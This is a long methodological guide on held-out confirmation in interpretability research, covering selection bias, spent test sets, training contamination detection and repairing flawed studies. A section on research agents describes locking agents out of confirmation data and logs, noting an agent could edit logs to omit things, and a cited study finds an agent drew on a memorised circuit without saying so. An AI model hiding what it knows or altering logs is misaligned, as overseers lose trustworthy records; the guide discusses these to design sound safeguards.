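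These figures overstate the winner's curse. The reference value is the score of SIREN's weighting rule, which gives better candidates little extra weight. Under the main settings, a candidate with an accuracy of 0.30 gets only about 5% more weight than one with 0.25, so the rule is close to a plain average over the shortlist. The best candidate should score above that average even without luck. Zhang and colleagues also picked the winner on one half of the items and scored it on the other, averaging over repeated splits. This avoids the winner's curse, but the result was still 2.25 points above the reference, so most of the 3.06 points probably reflects the difference between the rules. They acknowledge that their comparison mixes this difference with the winner's curse, and they report a separate analysis in which each method has its own target.

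A team testing attention heads usually wants to measure the effect of particular heads, not the expected result of a selection rule. A plain confirmation of the frozen list is simpler and measures that effect.

### Spent confirmation sets

Once a team has seen the detailed results, the safest policy is to stop using the confirmation set to confirm findings. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) followed this policy after a disappointing result. Sion asked whether a language model's activations contain information about a path that the model decides not to take. Each prompt described a small graph with two possible first moves. Sion used a probe to identify a state on the unchosen path, from six candidates, based on the activations of Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model, just before it answered. The prompts came in related pairs, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both prompts.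 Independent guessing would achieve this about 2.8% of the time.

Sion generated separate families of prompts for development and for a locked test. The best probe scored 0.030 on the development pairs, while a baseline that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice scored 0.156. Although failure was therefore likely, Sion froze the probe, the baselines and the pass rule, which required the probe to beat all four baselines.

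Sion ran the locked test once, on 293 pairs from 200 families. The probe scored 0.020, with a 95% interval of 0.007 to 0.038, and the text-and-choice baseline scored 0.195. The probe beat one of the four baselines, so it failed the test. Sion then declared that the locked set could no longer be used to select new methods.

All later work used development data, and Sion labelled it exploratory. The probe could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt, so its failure was only weak evidence about unchosen paths. A redesigned probe identified the unchosen state in 69% of development pairs. But each graph had only two states at that depth, so a control could identify the chosen state and then name the other one. This control was right in 82% of pairs.

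Sion had redesigned the probe because of the failure on the locked pairs, so rerunning it on those pairs would not have been an independent test, though the score might well have been high. The rerun also could not have ruled out the simpler explanation, and Sion suspended a planned second test for that reason. A third version of the task fixed the problem but showed no clear signal. Sion decided against a new test because even 600 new families would have given it a power of only about 35%.

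A set is spent only for the claims that its results have influenced. Meiklejohn points out that he can still study crowd noise with a recording he used to adjust his song recogniser. But he can't use it to confirm that recogniser or any later version, even if he starts a new code branch or deletes the score. In the running example, the team can add its 256 spent items to the screening set for the next round. The next confirmation needs new templates as well as new prompts, because the team has already seen how the heads behave on the old templates. A team that expects to need a second attempt should set aside two batches of templates at the start and open only one.

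### A pipeline revised after the first result

Sometimes the first result exposes real faults in the analysis that should be corrected. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes such a case from a study of sparse autoencoder features. The researchers linked each feature to the token most enriched among its activations, then removed the feature and checked whether the model got worse at predicting that token in particular. On 1 September 2026, before the first run with matched controls, they committed to the endpoint, the selection rule and a condition for withdrawing the claim.

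In that run, 46% of 600 features passed, compared with 7% of control features. The researchers then made seven changes, including choosing a feature's token on one part of the text and testing it on another, removing only the feature's own contribution instead of a whole direction, and using three controls per feature instead of one. In the revised analysis, 45% of 405 features passed, compared with 0.5% of controls.

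The paper's appendix gives the first result, lists all seven changes, and states that the researchers made each one after seeing that result. For some changes it also gives the alternative figure. For example, counting as failures the features that were too rare to test lowers the pass rate from 45% to 31%. The revisions didn't create the main finding, since the gap between features and controls was already 39 percentage points in the first run. The very low rate for controls has weaker support because it appeared only after the revisions, and the paper reports no test of the revised analysis on fresh data. The researchers could have fixed the revised analysis and run it once on other text, which is easy to find.

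Another change favoured the paper's thesis that common tests accept meaningless candidates. In an experiment on matching the representations of two models, the usual similarity test rejected all of the first meaningless candidates. The researchers judged those candidates too weak and replaced them, and the test then accepted 12 of 20. This shows that such a test can fail, because one counterexample is enough. The 60% rate depends on which candidates they chose, so it isn't a general error rate. The paper discloses this choice too.

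### Research agents

An automated research agent is a program built around a language model that writes code, runs experiments and uses the results to decide what to try next. Meiklejohn observes that an agent that reads the evaluation report and proposes the next version is part of the leak, just as a person would be. This can happen without cheating, since the loops that Hu and Tang studied inflated their scores while doing only what their design required.

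An agent also makes it easy to try many variants. If it tries 10,000 useless ones on the confirmation items, the best will appear to have an effect of about 0.24 logits, assuming independent errors. It can try any number on the screening items, because the length of that search doesn't affect whether the confirmation is valid. The aim is therefore to keep confirmation results out of the search, and the permissions below are a stronger safeguard than an instruction not to open a folder.

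| Resource | What the agent may do | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Screening items and results | Read and write | Every variant, including abandoned ones |
| Confirmation items and all files computed from them | Nothing | Every read by a person or program |
| Confirmation program | Submit one list of heads | The submission's hash and time |
| Confirmation results | Nothing while the search continues | Who saw them, and every later change to the analysis |

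The confirmation program should run under a separate account and never execute the agent's code. Error messages should also be checked, since a crash report can contain the prompt that caused the crash. The agent must not be able to edit the logs, or it could leave things out of them.

Derived files are easy to overlook. If a shared cache contains average activations computed from the confirmation prompts, the agent can use information from those prompts without opening them. Meiklejohn's project deleted 1,120 derived files after finding a leaky split and a separate measurement error. An earlier integrity check had passed because it compared a recorded value with one recomputed from a cached file, and both came from the same contaminated computation. Hashes, manifests and successful checks show only that the files are consistent with each other, however many of them an agent produces.

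If an agent sees the confirmation results, starting a new session won't help as long as its notes and code remain. The team could return to a version saved before the leak and continue with an agent that has none of the later notes. This works only if the people directing the work haven't seen the results either, since their instructions could pass on the same information. Drawing new confirmation items is usually simpler.

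## When the studied model has already seen the items

The studied model may have trained on the items in a confirmation set even if nobody on the team has opened that set. Suppose a team takes 320 questions from a public exam and assigns 64 to screening and 256 to confirmation, with no topic appearing in both sets. If the developer's web crawl included the exam, the model may still have trained on all 320 questions and their answers. This problem is called training contamination, and the team cannot remove it by splitting the questions differently.

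### Effects on a score and on a head

If a model saw the test items in training, its score mixes its ability to solve the problems with its memory of the answers. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites an informal test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten Codeforces problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones.

Contamination can also mislead a study of a model's internals, even when the statistics work as they should. The confirmation still gives an unbiased estimate of a head's effect, but the estimate holds for a population of items that the model has partly memorised. If a share $c$ of the items in both sets is memorised, both stages estimate

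$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = c\,\theta_{\text{seen}} + (1-c)\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose that $c$ is 0.5, so half the items in each stage are memorised, and that a head only helps the model recall memorised answers. Its effect is 0.8 logits on memorised items and zero on others. The average effect is then 0.4 logits in both screening and confirmation, and the head easily passes. Testing more questions from the same exam will give the same result, even though the head does not help the model solve new questions.

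Contamination can also make a real effect harder to detect. If a head has an effect of 0.3 logits on new items and none on items whose answers the model recalls, the average effect falls to 0.15 logits when half the items are recalled. The head then passes the Bonferroni threshold for eight heads about 46% of the time, compared with 99% when all the items are new.

These effect sizes are invented, and a model can memorise items without its answers changing. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites work by Magar and Schwartz that distinguishes memorisation, in which a model has stored an item, from exploitation, in which the stored item changes its answer. The risk also depends on the task. In the running example, the right name is in the prompt, so a model gains little from having seen a particular pair of names, though it may well have seen a widely published template.

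### What each detection method needs

The choice of method depends mostly on what the researchers can access.

| Method | What it needs | What a positive result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data | The training data | The data contain the item or something close to it |
| Item-order test | Token probabilities and the published order | The model trained on the file in that order |
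| Completion test | Generated text | The model can reproduce the item |
| Canary string | Generated text and a marker added before publication | The model trained on text containing the marker |
| Probe on activations | Model weights and comparable unseen items | The model represents the two sets differently |
| Original against paraphrase | Right-or-wrong scores and rewritten items | The published wording helps the model |
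| Old items against new ones | Right-or-wrong scores and comparable new items | The model does better on published items |

### Searching the training data

Searching the training data gives the most direct evidence of whether a model has seen an item, but it can miss items that appear in a form the search doesn't cover. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) audited Tabula-8B, a language model that predicts a missing value in a table. The model's developers had released its training corpus of about 4 million tables, so Gorla and Puduppully could search it for the test data on which the model did best.

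One of these data sets describes women's participation in the labour force. All 753 of its test rows were in the training corpus, along with their answers, and the model's accuracy was 99.6%. Some column names differed slightly, such as "k618" for "kids618", so a search for exact copies of the rows with their column names would have missed them.

Another task was to name the weekday of an exercise session from its date and other details. The search found none of the sessions in the corpus, but it found 844 records in unrelated tables that contained both 30 November 2021 and the word "Tuesday". The model could have memorised which weekday belongs to which date without seeing any test rows. Gorla and Puduppully call this "task leakage".

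Gorla and Puduppully tested whether exposure explained Tabula-8B's success by training a comparison model from the same base on general instructions and examples of the answer format, but not on the corpus. They compared each model's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer. On 12 sets of financial data, where they had found many copied answers, Tabula-8B beat this baseline by 66.1 percentage points and the comparison model beat it by 48.2. On 14 other sets in the same format, the margins were 6.5 and 6.7 points. These results are consistent with memorisation, although the financial data could differ from the other sets in other ways. Gorla and Puduppully searched the corpus for only the best-performing data sets, and they acknowledge that such a search can show the presence of contamination but not its absence.

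### The order of the items

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for contamination that does not need the training data. A model trained on a benchmark file may assign a higher probability to the items in their published order than in a shuffled one. Benchmark items usually have no natural order, so a model that was not trained on the file should not have this tendency.

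The test divides the file into consecutive blocks. For each block, it computes

$$s_i=\log p(\text{published order})-\text{mean}\,\log p(\text{shuffled orders}),$$

then checks with a t-test whether the average of the $s_i$ is above zero.

To validate the test, Oren and colleagues planted ten test sets in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, each with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, but none of the three that appeared once. In further runs, detection became reliable at around four copies. When they tested four open models on eight benchmarks, they found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on one set of science questions, which they consider borderline after accounting for the number of tests.

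Braun points out that the order test cannot detect items that a model saw one at a time, reworded, or in a differently formatted file. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), researchers deliberately trained models on test sets, some of them translated. The order test flagged the models trained on the original MathQA questions and one trained on a German version of MMLU, but missed the rest.

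The test can give false alarms when the published order isn't arbitrary, for example when similar questions are grouped together. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the 57 files in MMLU because the test flagged models that could not have seen those files or were very unlikely to have. The test also requires the file as published. A team that has drawn 320 questions at random from a benchmark should test the benchmark's original file, since its own selection has a different order.

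Teams that compare ranks instead of using a t-test need enough shuffles for the smallest possible p-value to fall below their threshold, as with random sign flips. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) uses 10,000 shuffles because its strict threshold for 27 tests is 0.00037.

### Completion tests, canary strings and probes

In a completion test, researchers give the model the name of a data set and the beginning of an item, then check whether it produces the rest. This test needs only generated text, but it detects only strong memorisation, and a developer can train a model not to reveal its training data. Contamination tests can also disagree. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) compared five methods on GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and LLaMA-3-70b. For one of these models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics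 problems, one multiple-choice quiz gave a contamination score of 0.91 and another gave 0.16, while a completion test found no match. Not every method comes with a threshold for deciding when a model is contaminated.

A canary string is a unique marker that the creators of a benchmark put in its files. Developers can use it to filter the files out of their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on those files. Zhang and colleagues note that canaries can fail because people copy items without the string, benchmarks draw on older sources that never contained it, and a web page may quote the string without any items. Nobody can add a canary to copies already in circulation.

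Researchers who have the weights can try to detect contamination from the activations. Braun trained probes to distinguish possibly seen items from unseen ones. Such probes should use activations from before the answer begins. Otherwise they can pick up how well the model answers the question, which is the effect that contamination is supposed to explain. The two sets must also be similar enough that no one could tell from the text alone which set an item came from.

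Even with these precautions, Braun could not detect contamination in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. The only nominally significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 when Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction for differences between the texts. The models may have stored information that the linear probe missed, but researchers can't yet rely on this method to certify that a confirmation set is clean.

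### New wording and new items

The remaining methods compare performance on published items with performance on other items. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) used a language model to write two new versions of each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 science questions from ARC-Challenge, keeping the numbers, facts and answer the same. A model that does better on the originals may have memorised their wording.

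The originals may also be easier for some other reason. Opoku and Banahene cite Xiao and Cheng's *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), in which models that had not seen the HellaSwag benchmark scored about 21 percentage points lower on paraphrases of it. Opoku and Banahene therefore wrote 100 further items that had never been public, rewrote them in the same way, and measured how much rewriting alone changed the score.

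None of the five open models in the audit showed an advantage on the originals that met the preregistered rule. But the rule was very cautious. In simulations with a true advantage of ten points, it detected the advantage in only 5 to 11% of audits.

On ARC-Challenge, Phi-3-mini was more confident on the original questions but no more accurate. The difference in confidence (p = 0.017) would not be significant after correction for the ten comparisons. Still, such a difference would matter more in a study of attention heads than in a test of ability, because a logit difference can change while the answer stays the same.

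New questions can reveal a broader dependence on a benchmark. Opoku and Banahene describe GSM1k, a set of new problems matched to GSM8K, on which some families of models lost up to 8% in accuracy and others almost nothing. Matching is essential because unseen items chosen only for their recent date will also differ in topic and style. Braun cites evidence that a classifier can often tell such sets apart without using the model. Comparing older models with newer ones is no easier. Xiao and Cheng found that for 9 of 11 benchmarks, none of the 12 models they examined had finished training before the benchmark came out.

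### Leaking items on purpose

Opoku and Banahene also tested how much contamination a comparison with paraphrases can detect. They fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 texts that included 100 of the GSM8K problems in their published wording, and used the other 100 problems as controls. The table gives the change in accuracy on the leaked problems minus the change on the controls, in percentage points, averaged over four training runs for each model.

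| Model | Leaked wording | Unseen paraphrases | Difference an audit would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

About 76% of the average gain (95% interval 50 to 113%) carried over to paraphrases the models had never seen. An audit that compares originals with paraphrases would miss this share of the gain. For StableLM, its result would even have been in the wrong direction.

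The results varied considerably between training runs. The gain on the leaked wording differed by 8 or 9 points between the highest and lowest of a model's four runs, and the gain on paraphrases by 1 to 16 points. A single run is therefore a poor guide to a difference of about 6 points. But the extra runs hardly changed the estimated share and did not narrow its interval, because every run used the same 200 problems. (The figures for OLMo need particular care. In one run, its accuracy on the control problems fell by 34 points, so much of its "gain" came from forgetting less about the leaked ones.)

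A similar experiment on ARC-Challenge initially failed. Fine-tuning StableLM on 100 leaked questions lowered its accuracy on them by 18 points, while its accuracy on the control questions rose by 4 points. The leaked text gave the question, a list of options and a final line such as "Answer: A." But the scoring program showed the model only the question and compared how probable the text of each option was as a continuation.

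Fine-tuning taught the model to favour the first option in the list, presumably because that option followed the question in the leaked text. The model chose it for 68% of the leaked questions but only 19% of unseen ones. The training loss fell from 1.01 to 0.16, as it would in a successful run. Opoku and Banahene noticed the failure because they had decided in advance to require a gain of at least 5 points over the controls.

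Opoku and Banahene then changed the leaked text to the question followed directly by the right answer. Accuracy rose by 49 points relative to the controls on the leaked questions and by 51 on rewritten questions. The rewritten questions kept the original options, so a memorised answer worked just as well on them, and the audit could not detect the leak. When they reworded the options too, the gain was still about 20 points on average over four runs. Fine-tuning without any leaked questions produced differences of at most 2 points, so fine-tuning alone does not explain these gains. They disclose that running another study on ARC broke the rules for the failed experiment.

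These were small models that saw a concentrated leak three times during fine-tuning. A few copies among the billions of texts used in pretraining could have a much weaker effect. The experiments still give a team good reason not to rely on paraphrasing to clean a contaminated confirmation set.

For a study of attention heads, a more useful check is to measure the chosen heads on both published items and comparable new ones. This can take many items. Xiao and Cheng take 2.8 standard errors as the smallest effect that a two-sided 5% test detects with 80% power. With 128 published and 128 new items, the standard error of the difference between the two sets is 0.125 logits, so the comparison can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.35 logits. Detecting a difference of 0.2 logits takes 392 items of each kind.

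A team could also copy the positive control by fine-tuning the model on half of its items and comparing the heads' effects on the two halves. Fine-tuning may change the heads, so this would show what contamination can do to such a measurement, but not whether it affected the original model. The leaked text should also match the measurement. For example, if the team measures the logit of a name right after the prompt, the leaked text should have the name in that position.

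### Keeping items out of the training data

Items written after the studied model finished training cannot have been in its training data, though the material they draw on might have been. Once the team publishes the items, later models may train on them, so Opoku and Banahene advise treating their own released items as used. Keeping the item generator or test set private delays such training, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a company may store the items researchers send to its hosted model and train on them later. Researchers can avoid this risk by running an open model on their own computers.

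Developers could spare researchers much of this work by reporting which public test items were in their training data. Zhang and colleagues examined the leading models of 30 developers and found enough information about overlap for nine. Four of the nine had open training data. For the other five, the developer had published an analysis of overlap or described how it filtered the data. The threshold was low, since they did not judge how good the analyses were.

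That count covers models with results from before September 2024, but papers from 2026 still describe undisclosed training data as the norm. Opoku and Banahene write that the training data are unknown for most models, and they included an OLMo model in their audit partly because its data are public. Researchers who study internals can often choose their model, so when contamination is a serious concern, they should prefer one with searchable training data, such as OLMo or Pythia.

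Because published training data may be incomplete, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a verifiable record of training. At each step, the software stores a hash of the data batch and a compact fingerprint of the model's weights before and after the update. It links these entries in a chain that later changes would break. It also replays a random sample of steps to check that the recorded data produce the recorded weights. A verifier can then use the record to ask whether a particular text was in the training data.

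Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, replaying 1% of the steps. At the largest size, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. This overhead is modest, but the largest current models are far bigger, and the system cannot produce records for models that have already finished training.

It also works less well for small sets of items. A single batch can hold 256 short prompts, and a developer who falsified one batch would probably escape a check that replays 1% of steps. Accidental contamination is easier to find, because an honest record includes the batch. But the queries, like any hash check, would miss reworded copies. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter the recording program, even though the program runs on the developer's own computers.

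### Agents that already know the answer

Training data can also contain the findings of earlier research on model internals, which is a problem when a language model does the research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what each component of a known circuit does. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments such as activation patching, and revised its hypotheses until it reached a conclusion. It then grouped components with similar functions.

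Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits that human researchers had already described. Another language model, GPT-5, judged whether each explanation matched the published one. Many of the agent's explanations matched. But the agent, which used an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, did no better overall than a simpler system in which Claude explained a fixed set of results in one pass.

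One of the circuits is the one GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed individual heads by number and described their roles. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. This would have been easy to miss, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used its own terms, and made mistakes.

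To test whether the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance hardly changed until the shuffled results made up 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so the agent must have used the evidence to some extent. The results at lower noise levels are ambiguous, because the agent might have recognised the real pattern despite the noise or filled the gaps from memory. Claude could also guess a plausible mechanism for at least one other task without recalling the published circuit, so an agent that has not memorised a finding might still guess it correctly.

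Haklay and colleagues suggest a measure that needs no published answer. They swap weights between two heads and record how much the model's output changes. Heads with the same function should be nearly interchangeable, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. Higher scores are better. The published grouping of the name circuit scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28.

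Researchers could also renumber the heads as a safeguard. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so rearranging the heads within a layer doesn't change what the model computes. An agent that recalled a head's published number would then usually name the wrong head, though it could still remember which kinds of heads to look for.

A confirmation is still valid if the agent recalled a head from a paper instead of finding it by experiment, because new items can test the head either way. But the agent's answer is then not an independent rediscovery. If the agent remembers heads from an earlier study, the choice of heads also depended on that study's items, so the team has to keep its confirmation items separate from those as well.

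## Repairing and judging a finished study

Suppose the team in the running example already has its results when it finds that 40 of its 256 confirmation items are reworded copies of screening items. It doesn't have to discard the study, since the other 216 items may still be good evidence. Because the team has seen the effects, a colleague who hasn't should ideally mark the affected items, using a written definition of a copy.

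### Removing the affected items

The team should count the overlap both by item and by family, because the share can be much higher by family. Of the 256 confirmation prompts, 40, or 16%, also occur in the screening set. Suppose the 256 prompts come from 32 templates with eight prompts each, and the 40 copies belong to 12 templates that also occur in the screening set. The overlap by family is then 12 of 32, or 38%. If the claim is about new prompts in familiar templates, the team only has to remove the 40 copies. If the claim is about new templates, the team has to remove all 96 prompts that use those 12 templates, which leaves 160.

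For the narrower claim, the team recomputes every result on the 216 unaffected items. The table shows the results for one head, calculated as if the items were independent.

| Items | Number | Average effect (logits) | 95% interval | Bonferroni limit for eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 256 | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.32 | 0.156 |
| Affected | 40 | 0.47 | 0.16 to 0.78 | – |
| Unaffected | 216 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.170 |

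The corrected estimate is 0.15 logits, and its interval is 9% wider than the original. The head met the Bonferroni threshold before the correction but no longer does. Under Holm's procedure, the outcome also depends on the other heads' p-values, so the team has to recompute all eight even if it doubts only one. The head may well have a real effect, but the study no longer confirms it under the rule the team set.

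The team should also compare the affected items with the unaffected ones, because a large difference suggests that the copies carried over selection bias from the screen. Here the difference is 0.32 logits, with a 95% interval of −0.02 to 0.66. That is compatible with no difference, but it is only weak reassurance, because a comparison of 40 items with 216 would detect even the full selection bias of 0.40 logits less than two thirds of the time. The team should therefore remove the copies whatever the comparison shows.

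Sometimes a team knows roughly how many items overlap but not which ones, perhaps because it has lost the build records. It can't remove those items, but it can bound the bias with the earlier formula $f\rho b$. The bias is about 0.06 logits if $f$ is 40/256, $\rho$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.40. A more cautious bound replaces $b$ with the head's own average in the screen. If that average was 0.45 logits and the head has no true effect, all 0.45 was luck, and the bias is about 0.07. Subtracting this from 0.20 leaves 0.13, which is below the original limit of 0.156, so the head might not have passed without the overlap.

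### Collecting new items

The remaining set is large enough if it has adequate power. For a head with a true effect of 0.2 logits, 216 items give 67% power, compared with 76% for the original 256. Removing whole templates leaves 160 items and only 51% power, so a failure to confirm the effect would be weak evidence against it.

The team could write 40 replacements from unrelated families to restore the planned 256 items. This is valid if the team commits to adding them whatever the results on the other 216. If it adds them only because the head fell short, the head gets a second chance to pass. In the example, the head would pass if the replacements averaged at least 0.19 logits, which has about a 40% chance of happening if the head's true effect is 0.15. A completely new set of about 280 items would be more informative and would also protect against any changes the team made after seeing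 the first results.

Teams that can't obtain new items may be able to correct their estimate for the selection. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) review several ways to do this in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They note that analytical corrections have to be tailored to the selection method and generally assume that the estimates were unbiased before selection. A head's average effect over a random sample of items satisfies that assumption, but tailoring the correction is harder if the team chose its heads informally.

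If none of this is possible, the team should report the result as exploratory, or as an estimate on items that partly overlap with the screening set. It should also remove words such as "held-out" and "confirmed" from the title, abstract and methods section.

### A withdrawn claim of separation

*Where Grounding Accuracy Lives on the IoU Curve* is an example of such a change. It studies models that draw a box around the object a sentence describes. In its method, the model takes a second, closer look at its first answer and adjusts the box. The paper withdraws the claim, made in an earlier account of the work, that a "test firewall" separated development from testing.

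The supposedly separate set contained 2,000 examples. None of their images had appeared in certain earlier pilots, but the examples came from a test file that had already been scored. The project also used them twice, to evaluate one part of the method and then the whole method. The full test set of 31,921 examples had also influenced development, through analyses of object size and image source. The paper keeps a narrower claim, that the 2,000 examples are a useful engineering check because each version of the method runs on the same examples. It calls all results on this test set retrospective and says that their intervals don't account for the earlier choices.

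The project also tested the frozen method on other data. Average accuracy rose by 3.07 percentage points on the reused test set, 0.65 on a related family of data sets and 0.97 on a data set that had played no part in development. The larger gain on the reused set may reflect selection bias, but part of it could be real because the data sets also differ. The method gives small objects an extra high-resolution pass, and it did so for 20.8% of the examples in the reused set but only 7.2% in the related family.

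For future work, the paper recommends a permanent key for every record, checksums for result files, and the content hashes and access log described earlier. File names and labels aren't enough, as one of the project's archived runs shows. The run was labeled as an experiment that removes a safeguard from the method, and it scored 64.6% on the strictest accuracy measure. But it had used the safeguard, with different input predictions. When the project actually removed the safeguard, the score was 56.4%.

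### A reader's checklist

The same paper lists the data sets used at each stage and describes its incomplete entries as "a provenance gap, not evidence of separation". Readers can treat incomplete records in any study the same way. Missing evidence doesn't prove that the sets overlap, but it limits what the study can claim. In the table, each claim also requires the evidence in the rows above it.

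| Evidence to look for | What its absence means | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Two item lists with no shared entry | The confirmation may have reused screening items | The effect holds on other prompts from the same families |
| A split by family and a search for near-copies with known recall | Luck from the screen may have carried over through related items | The effect holds in new families of the same kind |
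| A dated record of the heads, measure and pass rule | The team may have adjusted the analysis to the results | The new families confirm the effect at the stated error rate |
| An access log, or items drawn after the freeze | Nobody can rule out earlier use of the items | The confirmation is independent of the choice of heads |
| A second confirmation on items from another source | The effect may depend on how the team built its items | The effect also holds for the second source |

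A reader with time for only one check should look for the unit used to split the data. Many papers report that no item appears in both sets, but far fewer explain how they handled items that share a template or source document, or that paraphrase each other.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

A study can meet every condition in the table and still support a wrong explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure. (The title refers to researchers who scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "active" regions because it didn't correct for the number of tests.)

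| Failure | Example with attention heads | What new items can do |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result varies with the data, seed or settings, or lacks a correction for many tests | A useless head comes first among 784 | Remove the selection bias and measure variation between items, but not between settings |
| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | The behaviour depends on most of the model, so no set of eight heads accounts for it | Measure how poor the fit is |
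| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Either of two groups of heads can produce the right name | Nothing, if both explanations predict the same results on every item |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | A probe can read the name from a head, and the team concludes that the head chooses the name | Nothing, because they repeat the same measurement |

New items therefore address part of the first failure and help reveal the second. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem and illustrates it with a tiny model. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Keeping only $A$ and setting $B$ to zero gives the right output for every input, and so does keeping only $B$ and setting $A$ to zero. Both "circuits" would pass any confirmation, however many inputs it used. In a screen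 that removes one part at a time, neither part would appear to matter.

A different intervention can distinguish the explanations. Suppose the researcher sets $A$ to 1 when the input is 0. The real model outputs 1, but the explanation that contains only $B$ predicts 0. The corresponding test on $B$ rules out the explanation that contains only $A$, which leaves the one with both parts. Testing more inputs without new interventions would not have distinguished them.

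### Random networks as a control

For a mismatch between measure and claim, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on networks that can't contain the proposed mechanism, such as copies of the model with random weights. If $T$ is the score of the explanation and $B$ the number of random copies, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1}.$$

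One experiment trained linear probes on each layer of BERT, an early language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It used 1,000 sentences and ten-fold cross-validation, so each probe was tested on sentences it had not trained on. Accuracy was clearly better than chance at every layer, but at no layer was it statistically distinguishable from the accuracy at the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words go with praise. Testing on new sentences would therefore confirm the probe's accuracy without showing that BERT had learned anything about sentiment.

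The control can also support a finding. Another experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. The probes explained about 45% of the variance even when they used only the model's initial word representations. Passing these representations through random layers lowered the figure to about 38%, while probes on the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than those on the random layers. So the trained layers add something to what the words already provide.

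Random weights are a less demanding control for ablation than matched control heads from the same model. A random network can't identify the right name, so its logit difference is already near zero and ablation can hardly reduce it. Nearly any head in a trained model would look important by comparison.

### When the analysis determines the conclusion

Testing on new items also doesn't show whether a result depends on the choice of analysis. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much that choice matters for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run and varied seven settings, including the method of finding the circuit, the type of ablation and the measure of success. Every option came from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file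 under the EU's AI Act, giving the circuit's size and whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers.

Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. Pairs of combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) described a large circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) described a small circuit in the late layers. The rate of disagreement was still 73.1% when both analyses used the same random sample of prompts, but it fell to 59.4% when they used the same measure of success.

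The figure of 73.2% partly reflects how the statements describe size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the analyses find something, though they don't agree well on where it is. The figure also depends on the mix of analyses, because one of the four measures of success supplied 52% of the circuits. The study covers only one model and one task.

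Still, the result shows a limit of any single confirmation. Two teams could freeze different but equally defensible analyses, confirm their circuits on new prompts, and publish contradictory accounts. Mahale suggests reporting what share of the defensible analyses lead to the most common conclusion. A team studying eight heads could do something similar by choosing a few alternative analyses before the freeze and reporting how many agree.

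### What a head does

A confirmed ablation shows that a head matters, and researchers often then say what the head does. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* tests that second step. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to add or subtract clock times. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. A probe could read information about the task from the heads. Restoring the leading head's original activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Many researchers would conclude from these results that the head represents the requested operation.

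If the head carried a separate signal for "add", moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should push the model towards adding. The move raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, but using an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338 nats. The head therefore seems to carry broad information about the prompt, and the experiment provides no evidence of a separate signal for "add".

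The study ran the full version of this test in about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and no head transferred its operation cleanly. These failures don't prove that such signals are absent. As a check, the study injected a direction known to carry a task. This raised the success rate from 27% to 80% in prompts that left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly requested the opposite. The method may therefore be unable to override a clear instruction even when it moves the right signal. The results do show that a head can pass three common tests without passing the fourth.

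### When the score prefers the worse circuit

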